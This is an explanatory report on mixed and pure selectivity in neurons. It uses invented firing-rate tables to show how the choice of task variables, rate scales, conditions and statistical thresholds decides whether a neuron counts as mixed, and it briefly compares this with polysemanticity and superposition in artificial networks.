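# How the Choice of Task Variables Decides Whether a Neuron Counts as Mixed or Pure

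## What it means for a neuron to be pure or mixed

In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on more than one feature of what an animal perceives, remembers or does, and pure selectivity if it depends on only one. Neuroscientists first described mixed selectivity in the frontal cortex of animals performing cognitive tasks, and have since reported it in many other regions, including the hippocampus and the amygdala. Researchers have found something similar in artificial neural networks, where single units respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In both fields, the label depends on which variables researchers choose, and a different choice can change a neuron's label from mixed to pure.

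### From spikes to three kinds of selectivity

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the number of spikes per second is the firing rate. The rate fluctuates even when nothing in the experiment changes, so experimenters average it over many trials of each situation. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, use an imaginary experiment to explain the next step. On every trial an animal goes left or right, and the pitch of a tone indicates which side is correct. Correct left choices earn the better reward in some parts of the session and correct right choices in others, a second factor they call the context.

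Pitch and context are task variables, the quantities an experimenter uses to describe trials. A condition is one combination of their values, so two pitches and two contexts make four conditions. A neuron is selective for a variable if its average firing rate differs reliably between that variable's values.

The rates below are invented, in spikes per second. Here is a neuron with pure selectivity for pitch:

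| | Left richer | Right richer |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 5 | 5 |
| High pitch | 15 | 15 |

The next neuron has linear mixed selectivity. A high pitch adds 10 spikes per second, the right-richer context adds 6, and the two effects simply sum:

| | Left richer | Right richer |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 5 | 11 |
| High pitch | 15 | 21 |

A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity fits no such sum. This one raises its rate only when a high pitch and the right-richer context coincide:

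| | Left richer | Right richer |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 5 | 5 |
| High pitch | 5 | 20 |

The rate of a pure or linear mixed neuron has the form $r(p,c) = r_0 + a(p) + b(c)$, where $p$ is pitch and $c$ is context. For a pure neuron, either $a$ or $b$ is zero. We can check whether a two-by-two table fits this form by adding the two rates on one diagonal and subtracting the two on the other. The result is 0 for the first two neurons and 15 for the third. A nonzero result means that the effect of pitch depends on the context, which statisticians call an interaction.

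Real averages are noisy and the leftover is never exactly zero, so researchers fit models instead. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* is a typical recent example. Its analysis predicts each neuron's firing rate from gaze content and social state, then adds a term for their interaction and compares the fits. It then classifies each neuron as pure for content, pure for state, linear mixed or nonlinear mixed.

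Usage varies, which makes published counts of "mixed" neurons hard to compare. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, classify additive mixing as "pure selectivity". Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, use the unqualified term "mixed selectivity" only for the nonlinear kind. The second neuron above would not count as mixed under either convention, but it does under that of Kaufman and colleagues, which this report uses from here on.

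### The activity matrix

Stacking the three neurons gives an activity matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per condition:

| | Low, left richer | Low, right richer | High, left richer | High, right richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure neuron | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Linear mixed neuron | 5 | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Nonlinear mixed neuron | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each column of the matrix is the whole population's response to one condition. With three neurons, that response is a point in a three-dimensional space where each axis is one neuron's firing rate. The geometry of the representation is the arrangement of these points, and its dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to locate them all. Each row is one neuron's response profile, and comparing rows shows whether neurons fall into groups with similar profiles. If the profiles vary without forming distinct groups, the population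 is category-free.

Testing whether neurons form groups is separate from measuring the population's dimensionality. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a population with or without clear groups can have low or high dimensionality, although having only a few groups limits how high it can be.

### Why mixing matters

Interest in nonlinear mixing comes mostly from an argument about what other neurons can do with a population's activity. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, point out that neurons can carry information that is hard to extract. The retina, for example, carries everything an animal needs for vision, yet extracting an object's identity from it takes a very elaborate visual system. They therefore ask what a simple downstream cell could extract, and use a linear readout as their standard. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a fixed weight, adds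 up the products and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. They regard this as a conservative assumption about real circuits because a single unit of an artificial network can do it.

Now suppose the animal must respond when either the pitch is high or the right side is richer, but not both. This rule is called exclusive-or. The readout has to respond to "high, left richer" and "low, right richer", and stay silent for the other two conditions.

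No linear readout can compute exclusive-or from pure and linear mixed neurons alone. For each such neuron, the two rates on one diagonal of its table have the same sum as the two on the other diagonal. Multiplying by weights and adding across neurons preserves that equality, so it also holds for the readout's totals. But exclusive-or requires both totals on one diagonal to lie above the threshold and both on the other to lie at or below it, which would make the two sums unequal. Adding more neurons of the same kinds or improving the training doesn't change this. Fusi and colleagues explain geometrically that the four points lie on a plane, with the conditions that belong together at opposite corners, and no flat cut separates one pair of corners from the other.

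Adding one nonlinear mixed neuron removes the obstacle. Subtracting its rate from the linear mixed neuron's rate in the matrix above gives 0, 6, 10 and 1 across the four columns. A threshold of 3 then picks out only the two middle conditions, as the rule requires. With all three neurons, the four points form the corners of a tetrahedron, so a linear readout can separate any subset of the conditions from the rest.

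With four conditions, the gain from mixed neurons is modest. There are 16 ways to sort the conditions into "respond" and "stay silent", and a linear readout of purely coded pitch and context can produce 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its mirror image. The gain grows quickly as each variable takes more values. For two variables with $k$ values each, Fusi and colleagues calculate that pure neurons can span at most $2k-1$ dimensions, counting one for the offset from the origin, while the maximum is $k^2$. With ten values per variable, that is 19 dimensions against 100, and the number of sortings available to a linear readout grows exponentially with the dimensionality.

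High dimensionality also requires neurons to differ in their nonlinear components. Kaufman and colleagues note that if every neuron in a population has the same nonlinear component, adding more such neurons adds no dimensions. Varied nonlinear mixing seems easy to produce, since it arises in nonlinear neurons with random connections. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports a significant interaction between choice and task phase in 99.9% of the neurons in a simulated random network of 1,000.

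Exclusive-or is also less artificial than it sounds. *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* points out that a rule has this form whenever the right response to a stimulus reverses with the context. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the reward's location was the exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one. Neurons in posterior cortex that mixed the two cues nonlinearly encoded that location.

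The argument proves only that if the final step is a linear readout, some neuron before that step must mix the variables nonlinearly. It does not prove that any particular brain area must do so, because a pure population could feed an intermediate layer that does the mixing. Evidence that a specific area does this mixing has to come from recordings. Fusi and colleagues cite some from monkey prefrontal cortex in which dimensionality fell on trials where the animals made errors.

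### What nonlinear mixing costs

Kaufman and colleagues name two disadvantages of nonlinear mixing, one of which is poorer generalisation. In the linear mixed neuron above, a high pitch adds 10 spikes per second in either context, so the weights a readout learns for pitch in one context also work in the other. In the nonlinear mixed neuron, pitch has no effect in one context and changes the rate by 15 spikes per second in the other. A readout trained on pitch only in the context where the left side is richer therefore learns nothing from this neuron that it can use in the other context.

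Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, tracked how a population changed along this trade-off during learning. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape, and the exclusive-or of the two predicted reward, so blue with square and green with diamond were rewarded and the other two pairs were not. The team recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, starting from the animals' first exposure to the task. Early in learning, linear decoders could read out colour, shape and their exclusive-or, roughly as random nonlinear mixing would produce. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode but the exclusive-or had not, and the average decoding accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting eight stimulus conditions into equal halves had dropped. When the animals saw new stimuli, the population came to represent the rule in a form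 that carried over from the old ones.

The result calls for some caution because the experiment had two animals and the electrodes sampled different neurons in every session. The monkeys also only had to hold their gaze, so the evidence that they learned is that they increasingly broke off unrewarded trials early. Still, the result fits the theory. High dimensionality is useful while an animal does not know which combination of variables matters. Once it knows, Fusi and colleagues would expect a code for just the relevant variable to be best.

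The other drawback, sensitivity to noise, is more doubtful. Kaufman and colleagues reason that in a nonlinear mixed code, a modest change in firing rates can correspond to a very different condition. But they add that the extra space between the points can also protect against noise, and Johnston and colleagues worked out when it does. In their simplest case, a pure code has one neuron for each shape and one for each colour, while a mixed code has one for each combination, such as red square. They hold the energy spent on spikes constant and compare the distance between the two most confusable stimuli in each code. With $K$ features and neurons that each respond to a combination of $O$ of them, the squared distance per unit of energy is $2O/K$. For two features, a fully mixed code therefore has twice the squared distance of a pure code. In many cases, the mixed code also makes orders of magnitude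 fewer decoding errors.

The mixed code needs more neurons than the pure code. With two features of ten values each, it needs 100, while the pure code needs 20. The result also assumes an optimal decoder, which is more powerful than the linear readout in the exclusive-or argument. Whether nonlinear mixing is fragile therefore depends on the readout.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Artificial neural networks consist of layers of units, each of which typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. A polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. One well-known unit in an image network responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates polysemanticity with what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

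Mixed selectivity differs from polysemanticity. Mixed selectivity concerns a neuron's response to task variables, which may be closely related. If an experimenter has crossed those variables, their interaction can be computed from a table of the neuron's responses. Calling a neuron polysemantic requires judging that the inputs it responds to are unrelated, even if nobody has varied them independently.

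People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction in its activity space, and the layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so when it represents more than $m$ features, their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

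Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel. If each feature is independently present with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, which is negligible for rare features. The decoder must be nonlinear, because the best linear one recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

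Superposition can make units polysemantic, but so can rotating the feature directions, so polysemantic units don't prove superposition. Consider a layer with two units, each responding to one of two features. If the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features and looks polysemantic. Yet the directions are still perpendicular, there are still only two features in two dimensions, and reversing the rotation restores the original responses. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, while the angles between feature directions do not. In the terms used above, the rotation turns two pure units into two linear mixed ones. It cannot produce nonlinear mixing, because sums of additive responses are also additive.

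Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. They also distinguish superposition from the neuroscientists' argument for mixing. Nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions that a population's activity occupies across conditions, whereas superposition fits more features into a fixed number of dimensions.

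### Whose variables?

Kaufman and colleagues define mixed selectivity as modulation of a neuron by more than one parameter "as defined by the experimenter", so the same neuron can count as mixed or pure depending on which parameters the experimenter chooses. For example, suppose a neuron in the macaque experiment fires at 15 spikes per second for blue with square and green with diamond, and at 5 for the other two pairs. It is as nonlinear as a neuron can be if the parameters are colour and shape, because its average rate is the same for both colours and for both shapes, and all of its modulation comes from their interaction. The same spikes make it pure if the parameter is whether the pair predicts reward. Wójcik and colleagues in effect allow for both descriptions, since they plot each neuron's selectivity on three axes, one for colour, one for shape and one for the exclusive-or.

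The usual ways of describing neurons can hide the choice of task variables. Vaccari and colleagues remark that researchers tend to call a neuron selective if it encodes position, even though position splits into a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, but mixed if it encodes position and context. The two cases differ in how similar the parts seem in meaning, and they ask for formal definitions of "feature" and "variable" to replace that impression. Without such definitions, it is unclear whether "mixed" describes the neuron alone or the neuron together with a list of variables, and, if the latter, what could make one list better than another.

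## Choosing the variables and how they are expressed

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, treat the choice of variables as the first step in classifying a neuron. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, call properties that vary with this choice "basis-dependent". A basis is the set of variables researchers use to describe the responses. Their conference abstract lists basis dependence among four reasons why findings about the neural code seem to contradict each other. Small invented tables are enough to work out which labels change and why.

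### Reward size, probability and expected value

Kaufman and colleagues remark that a neuron which looks mixed because it responds to both the size and the probability of a reward might be unmixed relative to action value, roughly what an action is worth to the animal. They give no numbers, so suppose an animal sees offers of one or two drops of juice, which it will receive with probability 0.5 or 1. One neuron's average rate, in spikes per second, is

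$$r = 4 + 8 \times \text{size} \times \text{probability}.$$

This gives four rates:

| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One drop | 8 | 12 |
| Two drops | 12 | 20 |

The average is 10 for one drop and 16 for two, so size has a main effect of 6. Probability also has a main effect of 6, because the left column averages 10 and the right column averages 16. The interaction contrast, which is the difference between the sums of the two diagonals, is (8 + 20) − (12 + 12) = 4. The neuron is therefore nonlinear mixed for size and probability.

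Now describe each offer by its expected value, which is size times probability:

| Offer | Expected value | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One drop, probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| One drop, probability 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Two drops, probability 0.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Two drops, probability 1 | 2 | 20 |

The rates lie on the straight line $r = 4 + 8 \times \text{expected value}$, so the neuron is pure for expected value.

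Every neuron is pure for some variable, because we can always define a variable as the neuron's own average rate in each condition. Being pure for expected value is more informative, because we can define expected value without looking at the neuron, and the neuron could have failed the test. One certain drop and an even chance of two drops have the same expected value, so a neuron that is pure for expected value has to fire at the same rate for both. A neuron with rates of 8, 12, 14 and 20 fails because no two of its rates are equal.

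A neuron that really encodes value might also fail, because animals need not value gambles at their expected value. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, write the subjective value of a quantity $q$ of juice, received with probability $p$ after a delay $t$, as roughly

$$V = \rho \, q \, p^{\alpha} e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\rho$ is how much the animal likes the juice, $\alpha$ its attitude to risk and $\tau$ its patience. Value combines the three quantities nonlinearly, so they conclude that any neuron encoding value will be nonlinear mixed for quantity, probability and delay. If $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are both 1 and there is no delay, $V$ is just the expected value. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ is 0.5, as for an animal that is fond of gambles. The four offers are then worth about 0.71, 1, 1.41 and 2, and a neuron firing at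 $4 + 8V$ has rates of about 9.7, 12, 15.3 and 20. It is pure for subjective value but not for expected value.

Researchers have to estimate quantities like $\alpha$ from an animal's choices, so the neuron's label can depend on how well they fit the animal's behaviour. Onken and colleagues needed such an estimate in their experiment, where two monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices. In one session, a unit of the preferred juice was worth 1.9 units of the other. This ratio varied somewhat between sessions, and several candidate variables, such as the value of the chosen juice, depended on it.

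Calling the reward neuron pure doesn't change what a readout can do with it. Suppose the readout also receives input from two other neurons, one that fires at 10 for one drop and 20 for two, and one that fires at 10 for probability 0.5 and 20 for probability 1. If it adds these two rates, multiplies the sum by 0.6 and subtracts the reward neuron's rate, it gets 4, 6, 6 and 4 for the four offers, so a threshold of 5 picks out the two middle ones. This is an exclusive-or of size and probability, which no linear readout can compute from only pure and linear mixed neurons for those variables. The readout can compute it here because the reward neuron encodes expected value, which depends on the interaction between size and probability.

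For the same reason, recordings from a single neuron may not distinguish between theories that sound opposed. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* contrasts category-free mixed selectivity, in which neurons respond to arbitrary and diverse combinations of factors, with "decision-variable selectivity", in which they encode quantities the task requires, such as the expected value of an action. A neuron with rates of 8, 12, 12 and 20 fits both. Across a population, however, the first theory predicts many differently shaped tables of rates, while the second predicts a few shapes that recur.

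### Changing the scale of the firing rates

We can also remove the reward neuron's interaction while keeping size and probability as the variables. Subtracting the baseline of 4 from its rates leaves 4, 8, 8 and 16, whose base-2 logarithms are 2, 3, 3 and 4. Both diagonals now sum to 6, so the interaction contrast is zero and the neuron is linear mixed. This works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so taking logarithms would also split the formula for subjective value into separate terms for quantity, probability and delay.

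However, the baseline has to be right. Without subtraction, the contrast between the logarithms is about 0.15. If we subtract 6 instead of 4, it is about −0.36, so even the sign of the interaction depends on our estimate of the neuron's firing rate when no reward is on offer.

Some interactions remain on any scale. For example, if a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second when a high pitch coincides with one context, and at 5 in the other three conditions, any transformation that preserves the order of the rates still gives three equal numbers and one larger number. The two diagonals of such a table can't have equal sums, as they would if there were no interaction. The interaction also remains for a neuron that fires at 15 in two diagonally opposite conditions and at 5 in the other two. The reward neuron's interaction can be removed because its rate rises with reward size at every probability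 and with probability at every reward size.

Which scale to use depends on the question. A linear readout adds up firing rates, not their logarithms, so raw rates are the right scale for studying what it can compute. There is less reason to favour raw rates when testing whether size and probability influence the neuron independently, and an interaction that disappears on a log scale is weak evidence against independence.

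### Sums and differences

Linear changes of variable are gentler. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of two offers, and suppose a neuron fires at $r = 10 + 4a$, which makes it pure for $a$. Now describe the offers by their sum, $u = a + b$, and their difference, $v = a - b$. Since $a = (u + v)/2$, the same rate is

$$r = 10 + 2u + 2v,$$

and the neuron is linear mixed. A neuron firing at $10 + 3a + 3b$ changes in the opposite direction, from linear mixed to pure for the sum.

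Tye and colleagues give a more everyday example of this, a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. If its activity follows the total amount of praise, they accept describing it as either pure for praise in general or mixed. It is pure for total praise only if it weights both kinds equally. For example, a neuron that adds 3 spikes per second for each written compliment and 5 for each spoken one is not pure for the total number of compliments.

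For any neuron whose rate is linear in $a$ and $b$, the general conversion is

$$r_0 + \alpha a + \beta b = r_0 + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}\,u + \frac{\alpha - \beta}{2}\,v.$$

A selective neuron is pure in the original variables if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero, and pure in the new ones if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal or opposite. A neuron with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$ is mixed in both. If the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ varies smoothly across a population, hardly any neuron is exactly pure in either set of variables. The choice of variables matters most when many neurons share a ratio. Onken and colleagues imagine two such populations, one with separate groups of neurons for the values of offers A and B, and another with separate groups for their sum and difference. Switching from the original variables to the new ones turns every neuron in the first population from pure to linear mixed,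 and does the reverse in the second.

Requiring the variables to be independent can rule out one of the two lists, but whether they are independent depends partly on which trials the experimenter runs. Tye and colleagues define mixed selectivity as modulation by multiple "statistically independent variables", which means that knowing one variable gives no information about the others. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each −1 or +1 and all four combinations are equally common. Then $a$ and $b$ are independent but their sum and difference are not, because if the sum is 2, the difference must be 0. Only the list with $a$ and $b$ meets the criterion. But if $a$ and $b$ vary continuously and independently along bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent, so both lists meet it.

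A linear recoding keeps linear neurons linear, but "linear" here is narrower than in "linear mixed selectivity", which allows each variable's separate effect to be a curve. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2014) notes this ambiguity in its use of "linear mixing" for neurons whose response to a pair of stimuli is a weighted average of their responses to each stimulus alone. The response to the pair is linear in those single-stimulus responses but not in the stimuli themselves.

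With curved responses, even a rotation of the variables can create an interaction. Imagine an animal on a three-by-three grid, with horizontal and vertical positions of −1, 0 and 1. A neuron fires at 15 spikes per second in the middle column and at 5 in the outer columns, so it is pure for horizontal position. Now describe the grid by its diagonals, using the sum and difference of the two coordinates. The midpoints of the grid's four edges form a complete two-by-two table:

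| | Difference −1 | Difference +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum −1 | 5 (left edge) | 15 (bottom edge) |
| Sum +1 | 15 (top edge) | 5 (right edge) |

This is the exclusive-or pattern, and no change in the scale of the rates will remove it. The neuron that was pure now counts as nonlinear mixed. A regression that treats horizontal position as a number would wrongly show no selectivity for horizontal position, because the best straight line through 5, 15 and 5 is flat.

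Rotating the task variables can therefore create nonlinear mixing, although rotating a population's activity cannot. Rotating the variables changes what "additive" refers to.

### When one variable is the product of two others

Tye and colleagues describe a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath. It later comes across both fruits and leans towards the one it smelled. Let $A$ be +1 if the breath smelled of banana and −1 if it smelled of strawberry, and let $B$ be +1 or −1 for the fruit the mouse is now sniffing. The product $X = AB$ is +1 if the two match and −1 if they don't. Here are two invented neurons, one responding to matches and the other to bananas:

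| Breath ($A$) | Fruit ($B$) | Match ($X$) | Match neuron | Fruit neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 15 | 15 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 5 | 15 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 15 | 5 |

If the variables are breath and fruit, the fruit neuron is pure and the match neuron is nonlinear mixed, with no main effects and a large interaction. If the variables are breath and match, the match neuron is pure and the fruit neuron is nonlinear mixed. The labels switch because match is the product of breath and fruit, $X = AB$, and fruit is also the product of breath and match. Multiplying $X$ by $A$ gives $A^2B$, and $A^2$ is always 1, so $B = AX$.

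We can write any neuron's rates over the four conditions as

$$r = r_0 + \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma AB.$$

In terms of $A$ and $X$, the same rates are $r_0 + \alpha A + \gamma X + \beta AX$. The coefficients keep their values, but $\beta$ becomes the interaction and $\gamma$ becomes a main effect. A linear mixed neuron with $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0$ therefore becomes nonlinear mixed. If the rates are written in terms of $B$ and $X$ instead, $\alpha$ becomes the interaction.

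A neuron is nonlinear mixed in all three descriptions if all three of its coefficients are nonzero. For example, if a neuron fires at 20 for a banana after banana breath and at 5 otherwise, each coefficient is 3.75. But even this neuron would not be mixed in a description that used "banana after banana breath" as a variable.

Whether fruit or match counts as the simple variable depends on which variables we start with. We define a match in terms of breath and fruit, but someone who starts with breath and match has to define "banana" as a match after banana breath or a mismatch after strawberry breath. The philosopher Nelson Goodman built his riddle about induction on the same symmetry, using artificial colour words. Statistical independence doesn't favour either list of variables, because if all four combinations are equally common, breath is independent of match just as it is of fruit. A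 reason for preferring one list has to come from outside the table. For instance, a fruit's smell reaches the nose directly, whereas the mouse has to remember an earlier smell to detect a match.

This choice also arises in published analyses. Blanchard and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in economic choice, while monkeys chose between two gambles. If the monkey chose the informative gamble, it learned the outcome soon afterwards. If it chose the other, it learned the outcome only at the end of the trial. Blanchard and colleagues analysed each neuron's response to the stakes and to informativeness. Onken and colleagues object that the neurons might instead have encoded the value of the informative offer or the value of the uninformative one. A neuron that encoded only the informative offer's value would respond to the stakes of the informative gamble but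 not to those of the other. It would be pure in the variables Onken and colleagues propose and nonlinear mixed in Blanchard's. Onken and colleagues don't test this possibility on Blanchard's recordings.

### Which properties depend on the description

A linear recoding preserves linearity but not purity, and a nonlinear recoding preserves neither. The table below adds other changes an analyst might make. "Additive" covers both pure and linear mixed neurons.

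| Change | Does a pure neuron stay pure? | Does an additive neuron stay additive? | Does the dimensionality stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers for one variable's values, such as log size for size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear recoding, such as sum and difference | Not always | Guaranteed only if its responses are straight lines | Yes |
| Nonlinear recoding, such as match for fruit | Not always | Not always | Yes |
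| New scale for the firing rates, such as logarithms | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Different conditions, or a different grouping of trials | Not always | Not always | Not always |

Dimensionality stays the same under the first three changes because they only rename the conditions. Kaufman and colleagues stress that we can compute dimensionality without knowing how the activity depends on any task variable. Renaming the conditions also doesn't change what a linear readout can separate. If a population has only pure breath neurons and pure match neurons, a linear readout can tell matches from mismatches but cannot tell the fruits apart, whichever variables we call basic.

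Changing the scale of the rates moves the points themselves. When the rates of the reward neuron and the two pure neurons are the axes, the four offers lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, which spans three dimensions, not counting the offset from the origin. If we subtract the reward neuron's baseline and then take logarithms of all the rates, the reward neuron's values become a sum of separate size and probability effects. The four points then lie on a plane, so the dimensionality falls to two.

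### How the conditions limit the answer

Leaving out conditions can hide an interaction completely. Suppose the experimenter never offers two drops with certainty. The remaining rates are 8, 12 and 12, which fit a sum of separate effects exactly, as any three rates would. The reward neuron would be classified as linear mixed, and the population's three points would lie on a plane.

Real experiments often leave out conditions for practical reasons. *INTENSE* (2026), which presents a method for finding selective neurons in calcium imaging, notes that place and object selectivity cannot be clearly separated when objects stay in fixed locations. In the simplest case, with one object that never moves, the experimenter never sees the same location without the object or the object in another location, which are the two conditions that would separate place from object. If a neuron fires more near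 the object, it could be responding to the place, the object or their combination.

The values chosen for a variable can also affect whether a neuron counts as selective for it. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated networks that received inputs at one of two frequencies and tested which cells distinguished them. Changing the frequencies from 8 and 16 hertz to 10 and 20 hertz caused an average of 22% of all cells to gain or lose selectivity (8% to 42% across networks). The variable was still input frequency, and the higher value was still double the lower. Some of these cells may have been close to the statistical threshold, so their responses need not have changed much.

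Grouping trials is a subtler choice, and according to Kaufman and colleagues it is the only one that affects the dimensionality of the responses themselves. Suppose an analyst sorts the reward trials by expected value, which merges the two offers worth 1. If both offers are equally common, the population's dimensionality falls from three to two. The merging also makes the pure size neuron look as if it tracks value. Its rate is 10 for one of the merged offers and 20 for the other, so its averages for expected values of 0.5, 1 and 2 are 10, 15 and 20.

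Dividing trials more finely raises the highest dimensionality an experiment could find, but often by less than the number of conditions suggests. If an analyst cuts a continuous variable such as stimulus strength into 20 bins, a neuron with a smooth response will fire at similar rates in neighbouring bins. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such conditions aren't independent, which lowers the attainable maximum. In the extreme case where every neuron's rate changes linearly with stimulus strength, the population has one dimension however many bins there are. This makes it hard to tell whether a measured dimensionality is close to the maximum.

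Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, adds that neuroscientists use the word for several quantities. The embedding dimensionality, which is the sense used so far, is the number of axes needed to hold the activity. The intrinsic dimensionality can be lower if the activity lies on a curved surface. His example is recordings from grid cells, neurons in the rat entorhinal cortex that fire when the rat is at regularly spaced locations. The activity of more than 100 recorded neurons occupied about six dimensions, but within those six it lay on the surface of a doughnut, which is two-dimensional.

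The distinction also applies to the reward experiment. Suppose one neuron fires at 8, 12 and 20 for expected values of 0.5, 1 and 2, while another fires at 8, 16 and 16. Both are pure for expected value, and that variable alone determines the population's activity. But the three pairs of firing rates don't lie on a straight line, so the embedding dimensionality is two. An embedding dimensionality above one therefore doesn't prove that the population encodes more than one variable.

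Perich thinks the low dimensionality in many early recordings was probably to be expected, given how constrained laboratory tasks are. He notes that activity in motor cortex has more dimensions when animals make a broad range of movements than when they only reach from point to point. Tye and colleagues point out that dimensionality also can't exceed the number of neurons or the number of conditions. $V$ two-valued variables make $2^V$ conditions, so two variables make four conditions and ten make 1,024. Laboratory experiments usually have few variables, and Tye and colleagues report that populations often reach the maximum dimensionality the task allows. Adding conditions can't reduce the number of axes needed for the points already there, so the measured dimensionality is a minimum for what the same population would show in a richer task.

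## Testing single neurons in prefrontal cortex

Once researchers have chosen their variables and conditions, they usually classify neurons one at a time with an analysis of variance (ANOVA). This method compares how much a neuron's spike count varies with the task variables to how much it varies between repeated trials of the same condition. Much of the evidence on mixed selectivity comes from applying it to neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing memory tasks. Researchers still disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is there and whether it helps the animals.

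### From spike counts to a label

With two variables, an ANOVA treats the spike count on a single trial as

$$y = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the main effects of the two variables' values. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is the part of that condition's average that the main effects don't explain. The two main effects and the interaction each get a p-value, the probability of an effect at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Researchers count a term as significant if its p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05, and label the neuron by its significant terms.

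In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested two monkeys on a memory task. The monkeys saw a white square, remembered its location for three seconds and then saw another square. If the locations matched, the animal had to keep looking at the centre of the screen; otherwise it had to look at the new square. The researchers classified neurons using two variables, the square's location and its epoch, meaning whether it came first or second in the trial. A neuron with one main effect and no interaction had "classic" selectivity, their term for pure. Two main effects without an interaction made it linear mixed, and a significant interaction made it nonlinear mixed, whatever the main effects. They found nonlinear mixed selectivity in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 neurons (4.4%) in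 the posterior parietal cortex, which is also active in memory tasks.

The meaning of "epoch" here depends on which trials the team analyzed. Nonmatching second squares always appeared at one reference location, so the team left them out. Every second square in the analysis therefore repeated the location of the first, and a neuron that responded differently to the two squares could have been sensitive to their order or to the repetition.

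### How trials and thresholds change the label

A neuron with a nonsignificant interaction may still be nonadditive. The reward neuron from the previous section fires at 8, 12, 12 and 20 spikes per second for its four offers. Its interaction contrast is 4, and its contrast for each main effect is 12 (for size, the summed rates for two drops minus the summed rates for one drop). If its single-trial rates vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 5, each contrast has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ trials per condition.

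With 10 trials per condition, the standard error is about 3.2. The main effects are then almost four standard errors from zero and the interaction only a little over one, so the neuron will probably be labelled linear mixed. With 100 trials, the interaction is also four standard errors from zero, and the same neuron will almost certainly be labelled nonlinear mixed. With only two trials, even each main effect would go undetected more often than not. If we treat the size of the noise as known, the chances of detecting the interaction are:

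| Trials per condition | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 9% |
| 40 | 72% | 48% |
| 100 | 98% | 92% |

A stricter threshold therefore shifts neurons from nonlinear mixed to linear mixed or pure, and recording more trials shifts them back. Interactions are especially likely to miss the threshold because they are often smaller than main effects, as in this neuron.

The test can also produce false positives. At a threshold of 0.05, it will find an interaction in about 5% of neurons that have none. If none of the neurons in the experiment with the white squares had a true interaction, we would expect about 20 false positives in the prefrontal sample and 33 in the parietal one. The actual counts were 35 and 29. The prefrontal count is well above chance, but the parietal count gives no evidence of nonlinear mixing in that region. Dang, Li and colleagues also found that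 prefrontal neurons were more selective overall, so they resampled the neurons to equalise selectivity. The gap between the regions narrowed but remained significant. When they matched both samples to the prefrontal level of selectivity, 8.6% of prefrontal neurons and 6.6% of parietal neurons showed an interaction.

*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* accounts for chance by testing whether each class contains more than 5% of the neurons. That threshold is the natural benchmark for an interaction but a strict one for linear mixing. A neuron with no selectivity would need two false positives and no third to count as linear mixed, which happens about 0.24% of the time if the tests are independent.

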